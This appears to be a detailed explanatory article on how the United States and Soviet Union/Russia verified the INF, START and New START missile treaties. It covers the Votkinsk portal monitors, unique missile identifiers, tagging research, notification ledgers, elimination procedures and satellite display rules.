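| July 1988 to March 1990 (INF) | Measured the canister; could have eight opened each year | The outside dimensions of every canister and the contents of those opened | That the unopened canisters held SS-25s |
| From late March 1990 (INF) | Also scanned the railcar | The dimensions of the second stage, which separated an SS-25 from an SS-20 | That nobody had altered the missile in ways the scan did not measure |
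| June 2001 to December 2009 (START only) | Measured and viewed the canister; recorded the missile's identifier | The number of canisters, their size and their identifiers | That each canister held a missile of the declared type |

The monitors knew less about a canister's contents in 2009 than in 1991. The right to scan canisters and the eight openings a year ended with the INF inspections in 2001. START had left imaging to a further agreement, and DTRA states that the treaty did not allow it. The INF ban on the SS-20 stayed in force, but the monitors could no longer look for one inside an SS-25 canister. This mattered less for START, because the treaty counted a canister as a missile whatever it held.

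GAO's *Arms Control*, a report by the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that OSIA carried out the inspections while other agencies interpreted the treaty and judged Soviet compliance. The two governments took disagreements to joint commissions, which UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes as a regular feature of the U.S.-Soviet treaties. The INF commission spent much of its first 18 months on the two portals.

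The official history names one major exception to smooth monitoring, the 1990 dispute, but it covers only the first three years. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review of U.S. government reports, notes that the Soviets corrected some early INF problems without admitting to breaking the rules. DTRA's 2007 fact sheet mentions no complaint about START monitoring at Votkinsk, but agencies don't usually air complaints in fact sheets.

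DTRA also gives no total for the missiles that passed through the gate. The signed monthly reports went to the two governments, so an outsider cannot use DTRA's account to compare the monitors' count with Russia's declarations. The published totals cover other work. An OSIA fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists 452 INF inspections, not counting the permanent monitoring, and 270 foreign teams that the agency escorted.

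The staff time is easier to estimate. The upper bound is about 640 person-years on the American side at one plant, assuming the maximum team of 30 from July 1988 to December 2009 and not counting escorts or staff at home. Under START the monitors were DTRA staff and contractors who served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks before going home. Hughes's initial contract was worth $1.8 million, which did not cover flights, equipment, housing or salaries for government staff. OSIA had 241 people in total at the end of 1990, when it worked almost entirely on the INF Treaty.

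### Closing the post

START was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and the right to keep monitors at Votkinsk would expire with it. Its successor, New START, did not provide for a monitoring post at the gate. On 20 October, American and Russian representatives in Geneva signed an agreement on how to close the post. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had not yet consented, so the United States and Russia applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) reproduces the agreement from a U.S. diplomatic cable.

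That left 46 days until the treaty expired. By then, the team leader had to deliver a last monthly report, the monitors had to stop work and leave Russia, and the trucks taking their equipment home through Belarus had to be out of that country. Russia would supply vehicles, packing materials and handling equipment on request, mostly at American expense.

Russian escorts and technical experts could examine everything the Americans were taking home, with monitors present. Equipment that both sides had kept under a "dual key" system was to return to the United States unless the team leader and the escort agreed otherwise. The Americans could leave other property behind if it was safe and fit for further use, and Russia could not tax it.

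The agreement also listed the buildings that Soviet engineers had put up for the INF monitors two decades earlier. The Americans had to hand back their headquarters, the Roosevelt Building, along with a warehouse and the three residences, which they had named after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln.

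## Unique identifiers on each missile

Every missile that left Votkinsk under START kept the same number for the rest of its service. Monitors read the number at the gate, and inspectors could read it again years later at a base or when the owner destroyed the missile. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol, defines a unique identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applies with its own technology.

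In practice, the unique identifier was the factory's ordinary serial number. Soviet negotiators said that their serial numbers might be part of a longer number, in which case they would cover the rest. Neither side attached anything to the other's missiles.

### Where the number went and who could read it

Mobile missiles that existed when the treaty was signed carried their identifying number only on the launch canister. The Soviets said they were not certain which first stage was in which canister, and they would not open the canisters to check. For missiles that left the factory after signature, the owner had to number both the canister and the first stage, declare the two numbers as a fixed pair and never change them. The American Peacekeeper had no canister, so its number went on the first stage.

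Pairing the canister's number with the first stage's number dealt with a weakness in numbering only the canister. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, had warned that an owner could put an undeclared missile into a legal canister and take it through declared bases and repair shops. They suggested sealing each canister, for instance with a mesh of one continuous optical fiber that would record any cut. START used no seals, but if the owner had declared canister 4471 with first stage 8820 and inspectors later found stage 9015 inside, they would know that someone had switched the missile.

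Inspectors would rarely get the chance to check the number on the first stage. Annex 6 let them read it only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner took the missile out to destroy it. A switch could therefore go unnoticed for as long as the missile stayed in service. Missiles built before the treaty was signed had no declared pair to compare.

Reading the number on the canister was easier. At the factory, the host told the monitors each new missile's number before it reached the portal. Elsewhere, inspectors could read the numbers during checks of treaty data at bases and storage sites, visits to new facilities, inspections after large dispersals of launchers, and the conversion or destruction of missiles. The host's escort chose where the inspector stood, but the inspector had to be able to read the number accurately from there. If part of the launcher hid the number,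 the host had to copy it onto a surface that inspectors could see.

Inspectors could not read the number of a missile in a silo, including the silo-based SS-24s, because the owner would have had to pull the missile out. They also could not insist on reading a missile whose launcher was unable to return to its base for reasons outside the owner's control. The escort could either take them to that launcher or give them its coordinates. Annex 6 also refers to a separate exception for inspections after a dispersal.

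### What a number adds to a count

Counts from separate inspections have the same weakness as satellite photographs, because missiles can move between visits. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, and still don't know the total. Inspecting every site on the same day would give the total, but it would take a very large number of inspectors and show the other side where every missile was.

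If each missile has its own number, inspectors can combine the results of the three visits. If all 120 numbers are different, the owner had 120 missiles, allowing for any it built or destroyed during the year. If 20 of the numbers appear twice, it had 100. Inspectors can do this without seeing all the missiles at once, and without the owner revealing where they are between visits.

More importantly, unique identifiers let inspectors detect a violation without knowing the size of the whole force. Fetter and Garwin wrote that tags transform a numerical limit into "a ban on untagged items". A ban is easier to check than a limit because one sighting of a banned object is enough. Under START, the owner's declared list served the same purpose. If inspectors read a number that was not on the list, they had found an undeclared missile. If they read the same number at two distant bases on the same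 day, there were two missiles where the owner had declared one.

Such a finding would still need investigation, since a clerk might have miscopied a number or a notice might have been late. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* gave an owner up to five days to report a change in its data, and required notices about mobile ICBMs to include the missile's number. But the inspectors could ask about one particular missile, and the owner would have to account for it.

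### How many readings are enough

Inspectors have a good chance of finding a wrong number even if they check only some of the missiles. If a country has 300 mobile missiles and 15 of them carry numbers that are not on the declared list, inspectors who check 30 missiles at random have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15.

The chance that the first missile the inspectors read is in order is 285 out of 300. If it is, the chance that the second is also in order is 284 out of 299, and so on down to 256 out of 271 for the thirtieth. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives a 0.198 chance that the inspectors miss all 15, so they have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one.

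The general formula is:

**P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

Here N is the number of missiles, K is the number with wrong identifiers, n is the number whose identifiers inspectors read, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Inspectors are more likely to detect cheating when it is large. With 50 wrong numbers among the 300, the same 30 readings would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. With five the chance is 41 percent, and with one it is 10 percent. This suits the American standard, which focused on militarily significant violations. Raising the chance from 80 to 95 percent in the original example takes 54 readings instead of 30.

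### Why inspectors did not get a random sample

These figures assume that every missile is equally likely to be read. START came closest to that in its first months. Between late February and late June 1995, each side could carry out baseline inspections, which were nearly a census because inspectors could visit all the restricted areas of a missile base and its maintenance facility.

Afterward, inspectors saw much less. The Inspection Protocol published by the U.S. State Department allowed each side fifteen data inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. Those fifteen also had to cover submarine and bomber bases, and each inspection of a suspect site used up one of them. At a base for road-mobile missiles, the team could inspect the maintenance facility and one restricted area of its choice.

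The readings therefore came in clusters. Suppose the 300 missiles are in 30 groups of ten, and inspectors visit three groups, again reading 30 numbers. If the 15 wrong numbers are spread over 15 different groups, the inspectors have an 89 percent chance of finding one. If the owner puts all 15 in two groups, the chance falls to 19 percent. An owner that knows which of its missiles are illegal would choose the second arrangement.

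The host would also have some warning of an inspection. The visiting side had to announce its team at least 16 hours before the team landed, then wait at least four more hours before naming the site. Within an hour of the naming, the host had to stop missiles from leaving the site. Launchers on the road had 24 hours to return. The escort had to account for every declared launcher that failed to return, but nobody would ask about an undeclared one. Its crew could leave it in the forest, so inspectors mostly saw missiles that the host was willing to show them.

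Fetter and Garwin thought a cheating government would invent reasons to delay or refuse an inspection rather than let inspectors find an untagged missile. They expected that the evidence of cheating was more likely to be a refused visit or a hurried movement of missiles out of a base. They also worried that if the public came to see a missing tag as the only real proof, governments might find it harder to act on weaker evidence.

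One proposal for finding road-mobile missiles would have sometimes given inspectors free access to a randomly chosen part of the region where the launchers drove. In the proposal's example, an owner has hidden 100 untagged missiles in the region, each inspection covers 1 percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of spotting any missile there. One inspection then has about an 18 percent chance of finding something. Four inspections a year would have an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation within two years, regardless of how many legal missiles the owner had. START's data inspections covered only declared sites and did not include such searches.

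The numbers still made cheating harder. An undeclared missile could not safely go to a declared base or repair shop, where inspectors might check its number. Its owner would need separate places to store and maintain it, and more people would know the secret. The formula also leaves out that inspectors could choose sites using satellite pictures and other intelligence, which could work better than choosing at random.

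### The tags that START left out

A plain number is easy to copy. Suppose an owner builds 15 extra missiles and gives each one the number of a different legal missile. Every number is now on the declared list. If inspectors read 30 of the 315 missiles at random and compare only the numbers, they have about a 12 percent chance of finding both missiles of a pair. The treaty's database made detection more likely because it listed each missile's location, so a copy at the wrong base would stand out. The owner could avoid that by keeping the copy out of sight.

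The United States spent $30 million over six years to develop tags that nobody could copy, according to *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006). Jim Fuller managed part of this work at the Department of Energy. Sandia National Laboratories began designing a tag for first-stage rocket motors in the mid-1980s. In 1988 or 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated Sandia's first version in a test for the Joint Staff. The Department of Energy then expanded the program to seven laboratories and regularly assigned one laboratory to attack another's design. The developers assumed that an opponent would have an unlimited budget and that no inspectors would be watching between visits.

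Sandia's design was the reflective particle tag. According to Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, it worked as follows:

1. A technician applied a patch of clear acrylic containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, directly to the surface of the missile. The flakes settled at random positions and angles.
2. A reader placed over the patch lit it from 20 directions in turn, and a small camera recorded the pattern of reflections each time.
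3. The inspectors kept these images as a reference.
4. At a later inspection, they took new images, and a computer calculated how closely the two sets matched. They could also examine the patch through a video microscope for signs of tampering.

To forge the tag, an owner would have to place every flake at the right spot and angle. Inspectors did not need to keep the pattern secret, because knowing it would not help anyone reproduce it. Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* explains that Sandia designed the tags to resist copying and transfer even if a determined adversary had them for years.

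The second leading design used the missile's own motor casing as the identifier, so it needed no patch. Many rocket motors have casings made of fibers set in epoxy, and no two pieces have quite the same internal structure. Pacific Northwest Laboratories scanned a spot on the casing with ultrasound and used the echoes as a fingerprint. A chip can also carry its own identifier if its maker builds one in. In tests, the scanner almost never mistook one sample for another, but it was sensitive to its exact position and too often failed to recognize a sample it had scanned before.

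That is a serious fault for an arms treaty, because if one unrecognized missile is evidence of a violation, a false alarm would mean accusing an honest owner of cheating. With an error rate of 1 percent, inspectors who read the identifiers on 30 legal missiles would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Fetter and Garwin warned that frequent false alarms would also help a cheating owner hide violations.

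The sources disagree about how close the ultrasonic tag came to use. Fuller writes that an interagency working group accepted both designs in 1991 and 1992, and that the Pentagon made them ready for inspectors. Hill and colleagues report that the laboratory itself recommended shelving the ultrasonic system after the tests, and that the Defense Nuclear Agency did not develop it further. Their account of the reflective particle tag fits Fuller's better, since they report that the agency had ten working systems and tested an improved version in April 1992 before putting the systems in storage.

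START had been signed nine months earlier, and its Annex 6 used a plain number as the identifier. American officials had demonstrated the reflective particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. Fuller does not know why the United States gave up on the tag. He suggests that one or both governments found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that the administration wanted to finish the treaty.

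The design of the Soviet missiles is another possible reason. The American program aimed to tag first stages, which on Soviet mobile missiles were out of reach inside the canisters. A tag on the canister would have been readable but would have proved only that the canister was genuine.

A plain number also met several of Fetter and Garwin's conditions for a good tag. It cost almost nothing, did not interfere with the missile and sent out no signal that an attacker could follow. But it could be copied, and they had required that a tag be impossible to copy. This weakness was acceptable partly because the Americans already had monitors at the factory. They would count any extra missile that left through the gate, whatever number it carried, so a copied number was useful mainly for missiles from a plant that nobody was watching.

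Concern about foreign tags on nuclear weapons continued after START. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues note that the owners of warheads may reject standard tags as unsafe or too intrusive. They revisit a Sandia idea from the early 1990s of keeping the tag separate from the weapon. An owner would hold one tag for each weapon it was allowed and show a tag for every weapon at an inspected site. Inspectors could count the pairs without touching a weapon. This works only if the owner can't rush spare tags to a site after learning of an inspection.

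### Numbers on every missile and bomber

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, still used the owner's plain numbers as identifiers, but required them on many more weapons. The rules are in its *Annex on Inspection Activities*.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with a number | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| Missile in a canister | One number on the canister and one on the first stage, declared as a pair; canister only if built before signature | The same number on the first stage and the canister |
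| Missile on its launcher | Inspectors could read every mobile missile in the area they inspected | Inspectors could read the missile they chose for a warhead count |
| Missile in storage | Inspectors could read every mobile missile at the site | Inspectors could read every missile at the site, except in some test launchers |

The change affected the United States most. Under START, it had to number only its Peacekeepers, while the Soviet Union had to number every mobile missile. Under New START, the United States had to number its silo and submarine missiles too.

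The new counting rules also made individual numbers more useful. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a missile now counted as non-deployed as soon as it left its launcher, even for maintenance, and its owner had five days to report the change. Because missiles moved in and out of the deployed total, the two governments needed to know which one had moved.

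New START also required the owner of a missile in a silo to copy its number onto the launcher or nearby. Inspectors could then read the number without removing the missile, but they saw only the owner's copy, and the missile itself could have carried a different number.

Inspectors could also read the numbers on fewer deployed missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) gives a limit of ten inspections a year at operational bases. At each one, inspectors read the number on one deployed missile, which they had chosen for a warhead count. If all ten inspections went to a force of 300 missiles, 15 of them with wrong numbers, and inspectors chose missiles at random, they would have about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one wrong number. Some inspections would go to submarine and bomber bases, which would lower that chance.

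The Union of Concerned Scientists, which supported the treaty, argued that the United States could still track Russia's mobile missiles using the numbers together with data exchanges, inspections and satellites. But Americans were no longer at the Votkinsk gate to read the number on each new missile, so no foreigner would read it unless an inspector later chose that missile at a base or storage site.

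## Data exchanges and notices of movement

START inspectors compared the number on a canister with a list in a shared database. Each government had to report changes to its own entries.

The treaty's database was its Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), which originally gave figures as of 1 September 1990. It listed each side's missiles, launchers and bombers by type and facility, and gave their technical data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, it did not include the identifiers of individual missiles, so the two sides had to exchange those separately.

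### Keeping the database current

The State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, or Notification Protocol, set the schedule:

- Within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side sent all its data as of that day, plus the identifier and location of every mobile ICBM.
- Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period, it sent a complete update.
- Within five days of any other change, it reported the change, with the date, the location and the identifier of any mobile ICBM involved.

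START entered into force on 5 December 1994, so the first full set of data was due by 4 January 1995. The first six-month period ran from January to June, and an update was due by 30 July.

The six-month updates mostly repeated what the five-day notices had already reported, which let each government check the other's reports. It could add six months of notices to the previous update and compare the result with the new one. If the two did not match, the other side had left out an event or reported it wrongly.

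One event could change several entries. For example, loading a missile onto an empty launcher changed the numbers of deployed launchers, spare launchers and spare missiles. The two governments agreed that one notice per event was enough, but there were still many kinds of notice. One list in the State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* has 153 entries.

Analysts also had to match each entry to a place in a satellite photograph. The State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* required coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is about 1.9 km). If two similar-looking sites were closer together than that, the owner had to give seconds as well. A government that still could not tell two sites apart could ask, and the owner had 15 days to reply.

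By 1 February every year, each side also had to tell the other how many deployed missiles and bombers of each type it expected to have at the end of the year. These numbers were not binding, but a side that was going to exceed them had to say so at least 30 days ahead.

### The channel

The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, government offices in Washington and Moscow that were in contact around the clock. Under Article VIII of the treaty, as published by the U.S. State Department, the receiving center had one hour to acknowledge a notice. The acknowledgment confirmed only that the notice had arrived, but it made it hard for either government to deny later that it had received one. Site diagrams and photographs went through diplomatic channels instead.

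According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notices were meant to help each side prepare for inspections and understand what its satellites detected. An analyst who saw nine launchers at a base that should have had ten could check whether the owner had reported moving one.

### Moving a missile between sites

START had different rules for moving a spare missile and for moving a deployed launcher with its missile aboard.

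The treaty called the movement of a spare missile between facilities a transit. The owner reported it within 48 hours after the trip ended, giving the missile's identifier, the two facilities, the dates and the means of transport. A transit could last up to 30 days, and the owner did not have to report the departure. The other government might therefore wait 32 days to learn where a missile had gone.

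Nearly every new road-mobile missile had to make such a trip. Factories and storage sites for a type of missile had to be at least 100 km from any deployment area for that type, and a base's own maintenance facility could hold only two spares of each type. A government therefore could not legally keep a large stock of spares next to its launchers.

Moving a deployed launcher and its missile to another base or facility counted as a relocation. The owner had to give notice at least 24 hours before departure, stating how many launchers were leaving, from where, to where and on what date. It sent a second notice within 48 hours after arrival, which added the missile identifiers. If the plans changed, it had to correct the departure notice at least 12 hours before the scheduled date.

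A relocation could take up to 25 days. If a road-mobile launcher traveled outside its deployment area, the owner had to record its position at least once every four days. The owner reported these positions only in the arrival notice, so the other side could not use them to follow the launcher during the move.

Relocations probably required advance notice because a launcher that left its base with a missile aboard was ready for use, and its unexplained departure could have looked like preparation for war. A spare missile in a railcar was less alarming. Advance notice also helped the other side check that no more than 15 percent of road-mobile launchers, or five if that was greater, were outside their restricted areas for relocation at one time. Routine drives within the deployment area required no notice, and dispersals had their own rules.

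### Leaving the factory under START and New START

It is easy to confuse START's rules for a new missile leaving its factory with those of New START.

Under START, the escort declared the missile to the monitors at the gate. The owner then had five days to add the missile to the database, and it sent a transit notice after the missile arrived at its destination. The Notification Protocol did not require the owner to tell the other government in advance that an ordinary missile was about to leave a declared factory. It did require advance notice in some special cases:

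- 48 hours before the first prototype of a new type of ICBM or submarine-launched missile left its factory
- 48 hours before a mobile launcher for prototype ICBMs left its factory
- 90 days before the first missile left a factory that the owner had not previously declared, which gave the other side time to prepare a monitoring post if the factory made mobile missiles

New START, which had no monitors at the factory gate, introduced the 48-hour notice for ordinary production. Each country had to notify the other at least 48 hours before a new solid-fueled ICBM or submarine-launched missile left its factory. This gave the other government time to point a satellite at the factory. The Department of Defense publishes a standard form for the notice.

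### The ledger

Together, the database and the notices worked like a ledger. For mobile ICBMs, it can be written as an equation:

**Declared stock = initial declaration + exits from factories − launches − eliminations − other agreed removals**

The stock included both deployed and spare missiles. A missile joined the stock when it first left its factory. Moving a missile changed the entries for individual sites but not the total.

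Suppose a government declares 300 mobile missiles. Over the next six months, 14 new ones leave the factory, and the government launches three in tests, destroys nine, and loses one in an accident. The next update should list 300 + 14 − 3 − 9 − 1 = 301 missiles. If it lists 300, the other side can compare identifiers to find out which one is missing.

The other side could check most of the terms independently. Its monitors counted missiles leaving the factories, and its inspectors watched the eliminations. Satellites could detect launches. After each test flight, the owner also had to hand over tapes of the telemetry, the measurements the missile had radioed back.

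The initial declaration was the hardest to check, because the inspections meant to confirm it covered only declared sites. If a country had never declared a missile, the counts would still add up, because that missile would be missing from all of them.

The data could also become outdated in a crisis. A government that dispersed its forces for operational reasons could suspend its notices, but it had to update the data within three days of ending the dispersal or resuming the notices.

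### One missile's notices

Take an invented SS-25 with canister number 4471 and first stage number 8820. Its owner would have sent these notices:

| Date | Event | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1996 | The missile leaves Votkinsk by rail | The escort declares it to the monitors at least 30 minutes ahead; the owner reports the new missile by 9 March |
| 8 March 1996 | It arrives at the maintenance facility of Base A | Transit notice by 10 March |
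| 20 March 1996 | A crew loads it onto a launcher that had been non-deployed | Notice of a change in data by 25 March |
| 11 May 1999 | The launcher and missile leave for Base B | Relocation notice at least 24 hours before |
| 19 May 1999 | They arrive at Base B | Arrival notice by 21 May, with the identifier and any positions recorded outside a deployment area |
| 23 August 2008 | The owner plans to start destroying the missile on 22 September | Elimination notice by this date, 30 days ahead |
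| 6 September 2008 | The missile arrives at the elimination facility, after crews have put another on its launcher | Transit notice by 8 September |
| 24 September 2008 | Inspectors see the last of the missile and its canister destroyed | Notice of a change in data by 29 September |

That makes eight notices in twelve and a half years, not counting the declaration at the gate. The missile was also included in the totals of each six-month update. Between May 1999 and August 2008, the owner sent no notices about it, and inspectors had to visit Base B to learn whether it was still there.

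### How a missile left the count

The usual way to remove a mobile missile from the count was to destroy it in front of inspectors at a declared facility. The State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) set out the steps:

1. Before the inspectors begin, the owner removes the warheads. It may also take out the guidance electronics, remove the missile from its canister, separate the stages and remove their fuel.
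2. The inspectors measure the missile and canister to confirm the type, and read the identifier.
3. The owner burns or blows up any stages that still contain fuel. It crushes, flattens, blows up or cuts in half the remaining motor casings and nozzles, along with the front section.
4. It crushes, flattens or blows up the canister, or cuts it up. If the canister consists of segments, the owner has to cut each one somewhere other than at a joint, presumably so that nobody can put it back together.
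5. The inspection team leader and an escort complete a factual report of what the team saw.

According to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, the inspecting government analyzed the report at home and then decided whether the owner had complied. The treaty did not require the owner to destroy the warheads it removed, and set no limits on what the owner did with them.

START's rules for eliminating launchers reflected experience with the INF Treaty. Soviet crews had cut sections off SS-23 launchers to eliminate them, then welded sections back onto some of them. START required the owner to cut at least 0.78 meters off the rear of a road-mobile launcher's chassis and banned reattaching anything that would make it longer. The owner could still use the shortened vehicle for other purposes, which the Soviet side had wanted for economic reasons.

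Silo missiles did not need this treatment, because START did not limit the total number of spares for silos. The owner could destroy a silo missile using its own methods and send a notice. The other side checked the destruction of the silo itself by satellite, and the owner had to leave the silo open to view for 90 days afterward.

A mobile missile could also leave the count in other ways:

- **Test flight.** The owner gave notice, and satellites could verify the launch. The empty canister remained, and the owner either destroyed it or refurbished it.
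- **Ground test.** The owner fired the motor on a test stand, or cut it up for testing, and then destroyed the remains under the usual procedures.
- **Damage beyond repair.** The owner destroyed the missile under the usual procedures, including inspection.
- **Museum display.** The owner made the missile unusable, and the other side had 30 days to inspect it. Each side could put no more than 20 missiles on display after signing the treaty.
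- **Accidental loss.** The owner reported the loss, with the assumed date and place and any known circumstances. The missile left the count on the owner's word.

### False entries

A false notice did not have to be caught at once. It stayed in the record, and later checks could contradict it. Missile 4471 shows what each check could expose:

| False entry | Later check that could expose it | What could still go wrong |
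|---|---|---|
| The owner reports the wrong identifier after the missile leaves Votkinsk, or never reports the missile | The monitors' reading at the gate and the signed monthly report | Monitors can't check a missile from a factory they don't watch |
| The transit notice puts the missile at Base A, but it went elsewhere | An inspection of Base A fails to find 4471 | The owner claims the missile has since left and is in transit, which can last 30 days |
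| The relocation notice lists one launcher, but two moved to Base B | Satellites or inspectors find an extra launcher at Base B | The owner keeps the extra launcher away from declared sites |
| The owner claims to destroy 4471 but presents a dummy | Inspectors measure the missile, read its number and watch the destruction | The owner has removed the fuel beforehand, so inspectors see only empty casings |
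| The owner reports a test launch that never happened | Satellites see no launch, and there are no genuine telemetry tapes | Very little, because a launch is hard to fake |
| The owner reports 4471 lost in an accident but keeps it | A later reading of 4471 anywhere | The owner keeps the missile hidden |

The dummy is the most worrying of these at an elimination. The owner would gain nothing by substituting another real missile for 4471, since that would destroy one missile to keep another. Empty casings would cost much less than a real missile. If the missile was out of its canister, inspectors could also look for the number 8820 on the first stage, but the owner could have copied it onto a dummy.

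A false accident report would have been easier to make, because it required no dummy and no inspection. But ICBMs are rarely lost, so a second or third report would have drawn attention. The owner would also have had to keep the missile away from declared bases, because its number would no longer have been on the list.

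## Basing areas, dispersals and displays in the open

For the nine years that missile 4471 spent at Base B, its crew could drive it around the surrounding countryside without its owner sending a notice. Article VI of START controlled this kind of movement by limiting where launchers could go.

### A small home in a large region

Deployed road-mobile launchers were based in restricted areas, which were declared home sites of at most five square kilometers. Each area could hold up to ten launchers, all carrying the same type of missile. The owner could build shelters there, but they could not have room for more launchers than it had declared for that area.

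The surrounding deployment area could cover up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. Launchers could drive around it for training, maintenance or testing. START called these trips routine movements, and a launcher had to end each one at the restricted area where it began.

A hypothetical base might have 36 launchers, with nine in each of four restricted areas. Together, the restricted areas cover at most 20 square kilometers, and satellites can photograph all of it. The deployment area can be 6,250 times as large. If all 36 launchers dispersed evenly across it, there would be one for about every 3,500 square kilometers.

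Deployment areas could not overlap, and each could have only one base for road-mobile missiles. According to the American commentary hosted by FAS, neither side planned to have more than one anyway, and the rule avoided questions about which base a launcher belonged to. The rule also gave each region its own ceiling. The invented base could have its 36 deployed launchers and two spares at its maintenance facility. If a satellite photographed 39 launchers in the region on one pass, and neither a relocation notice nor another declared site accounted for the extra one, analysts would have evidence of a violation without counting launchers anywhere else in the country.

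A launcher outside the deployment areas would also have needed an explanation, because launchers could leave those areas only to relocate, which required notice, or to disperse in a crisis.

Inside the deployment area, the rules were looser than U.S. intelligence agencies had wanted. START did not limit how many launchers could be out on routine movements, because those launchers had to stay in the area. Its 15 percent limit applied only to relocations. The treaty therefore allowed every shelter at a base to be empty on a given day.

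Missile trains had no deployment areas, so START allowed no more than half of the deployed rail launchers to be out on routine movements at once. The rest stayed in rail garrisons, and each side could have up to seven. A garrison could have at most two entrances and five parking sites, and all of its track had to be within 20 km of an entrance. In the garrison, every train carrying a given type of missile had to have the same makeup of launchers and support cars, which made the trains easier to identify.

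### What owners could still hide

Article IX banned concealment but made exceptions for ordinary cover at missile bases and in deployment areas, and for environmental shelters, which protect weapons from the weather. A satellite might therefore photograph nine closed shelters in a restricted area, and analysts would not be able to tell whether they held nine launchers or none.

The ban did apply at test ranges, where an owner could not hide the missile, the launcher or the connection between the two during a test. FAS explains that this helped the other side match each ICBM to its launcher. Analysts who had seen an SS-25 launcher on a test range would know what to look for at a base.

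Other rules made it harder to disguise an extra launcher as something else. Mobile training launchers, which could not fire a missile, had to look different from real launchers in ways that satellites could detect. START also limited transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry missiles and load them onto launchers, to 30 for each side, with no more than two for each type of missile in any deployment area.

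### How a display worked

Article XII gave each side the right to ask the other to display its launchers in the open, where the requesting side's satellites could see them. The treaty called these displays "cooperative measures". New START has no equivalent article.

Suppose the United States sends a request at 6 p.m. on Monday, local time, naming three restricted areas at a base. By 6 a.m. on Tuesday, crews must have opened the roofs of all the shelters in those areas and parked the launchers next to the shelters or halfway out of them, without nets or other cover. Everything has to stay that way until noon, 18 hours after the request.

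The Americans are therefore sure of six hours of display, and they get more if the crews finish preparing early. Because they choose when to send the request, they can time it so that those hours fall in daylight and include a satellite pass, though clouds may still block the view.

The open roofs mattered as much as the parked trucks, because a photograph of nine launchers outside nine closed shelters would not rule out a tenth inside one of them. Opening the roofs let a photograph show the full number of launchers in the area at that moment, whereas an ordinary photograph of a base gave only a minimum. According to FAS, the rule effectively required owners to build shelters with roofs that could open.

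But Article XII applied only to the launchers in the chosen areas, so crews did not have to bring back launchers that were away. If a photograph showed six launchers at an area with nine declared, the other three could be in the forest, and the Americans would learn nothing about them. Ten launchers at the same area would point to a violation. A display could therefore reveal too many launchers at a site, but it could not confirm that the owner had as many as it claimed. Because the treaty set ceilings, detecting extra launchers was more useful than confirming the declared number.

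An owner could cancel a display because of circumstances beyond its control, but it had to notify the other side, and the cancelled display did not use up that side's request. A government could not use a display and an inspection at the same site at the same time.

The rules for missile trains and bombers were similar. Crews had to move a whole train out of its shelter, and one request could cover eight parking sites, with no more than two in any garrison. A side could have at most 35 parking sites, so one request could cover nearly a quarter of them even if it had built them all. For bombers, one request covered every bomber at one air base except those that crews could not readily move.

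### How much of the force a year could show

Each side could make seven requests a year. A request for road-mobile launchers could cover restricted areas at one base, and those areas together could be home to no more than 10 percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers. The largest share that a year's displays could cover was therefore:

**7 requests × 10 percent = 70 percent**

If a force had 300 launchers split evenly among ten bases, each request could cover all 30 launchers at one base, and a year's requests could cover 210 launchers at seven bases.

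A government would reach 70 percent only if it used all seven requests on road-mobile launchers and never named the same area twice. The same seven requests also had to cover trains and bombers. A government that used two on trains and two on bombers would have three left for road-mobile launchers, enough to reach 30 percent.

Two other rules could lower the maximum. Each request covered whole restricted areas, which did not always add up to exactly 10 percent of the launchers. With 288 launchers in areas of nine, the limit is 28 launchers, so a request could cover only three areas, or 27 launchers. Seven requests would then cover 189 launchers, or 66 percent. Also, no base could be subject to more than two requests a year, so a side with only three bases could receive at most six requests for its road-mobile launchers, covering no more than 60 percent of them.

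All these figures refer to launchers based in the chosen areas, so satellites would see fewer if some were on the road. Analysts also could not add up the counts from displays held months apart, for the same reason they could not add up counts from ordinary photographs. But Article XII set no minimum interval between requests. As it was worded, a government could have requested displays at several bases at once and photographed them all on the same morning, though this would have left it few requests for the rest of the year.

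The 10 percent limit also protected the force. A launcher on display stood in the open for at least six hours at a place the other side had chosen, so an attacker would know where to aim. The other 90 percent could stay hidden. FAS gives some support for this reading. An owner could refuse displays in a crisis, and according to FAS, the two sides had agreed that the provisions open to suspension could endanger the survival of their forces or reveal militarily significant information.

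### What an owner could do in twelve hours

Suppose the owner of the base with 36 launchers keeps two extra ones there and is asked to display the restricted areas that hold them. The owner has 12 hours to move the two launchers and knows which areas the satellites will photograph. Article XII did not require the owner to keep vehicles at the site during that time, although an inspection would have required this within an hour of the owner learning that inspectors had chosen the base. The two launchers could drive a few kilometers into the forest and return after noon. On a satellite photograph, they would look like launchers on a routine movement. They could also wait in the base's maintenance facility, which a display did not cover.

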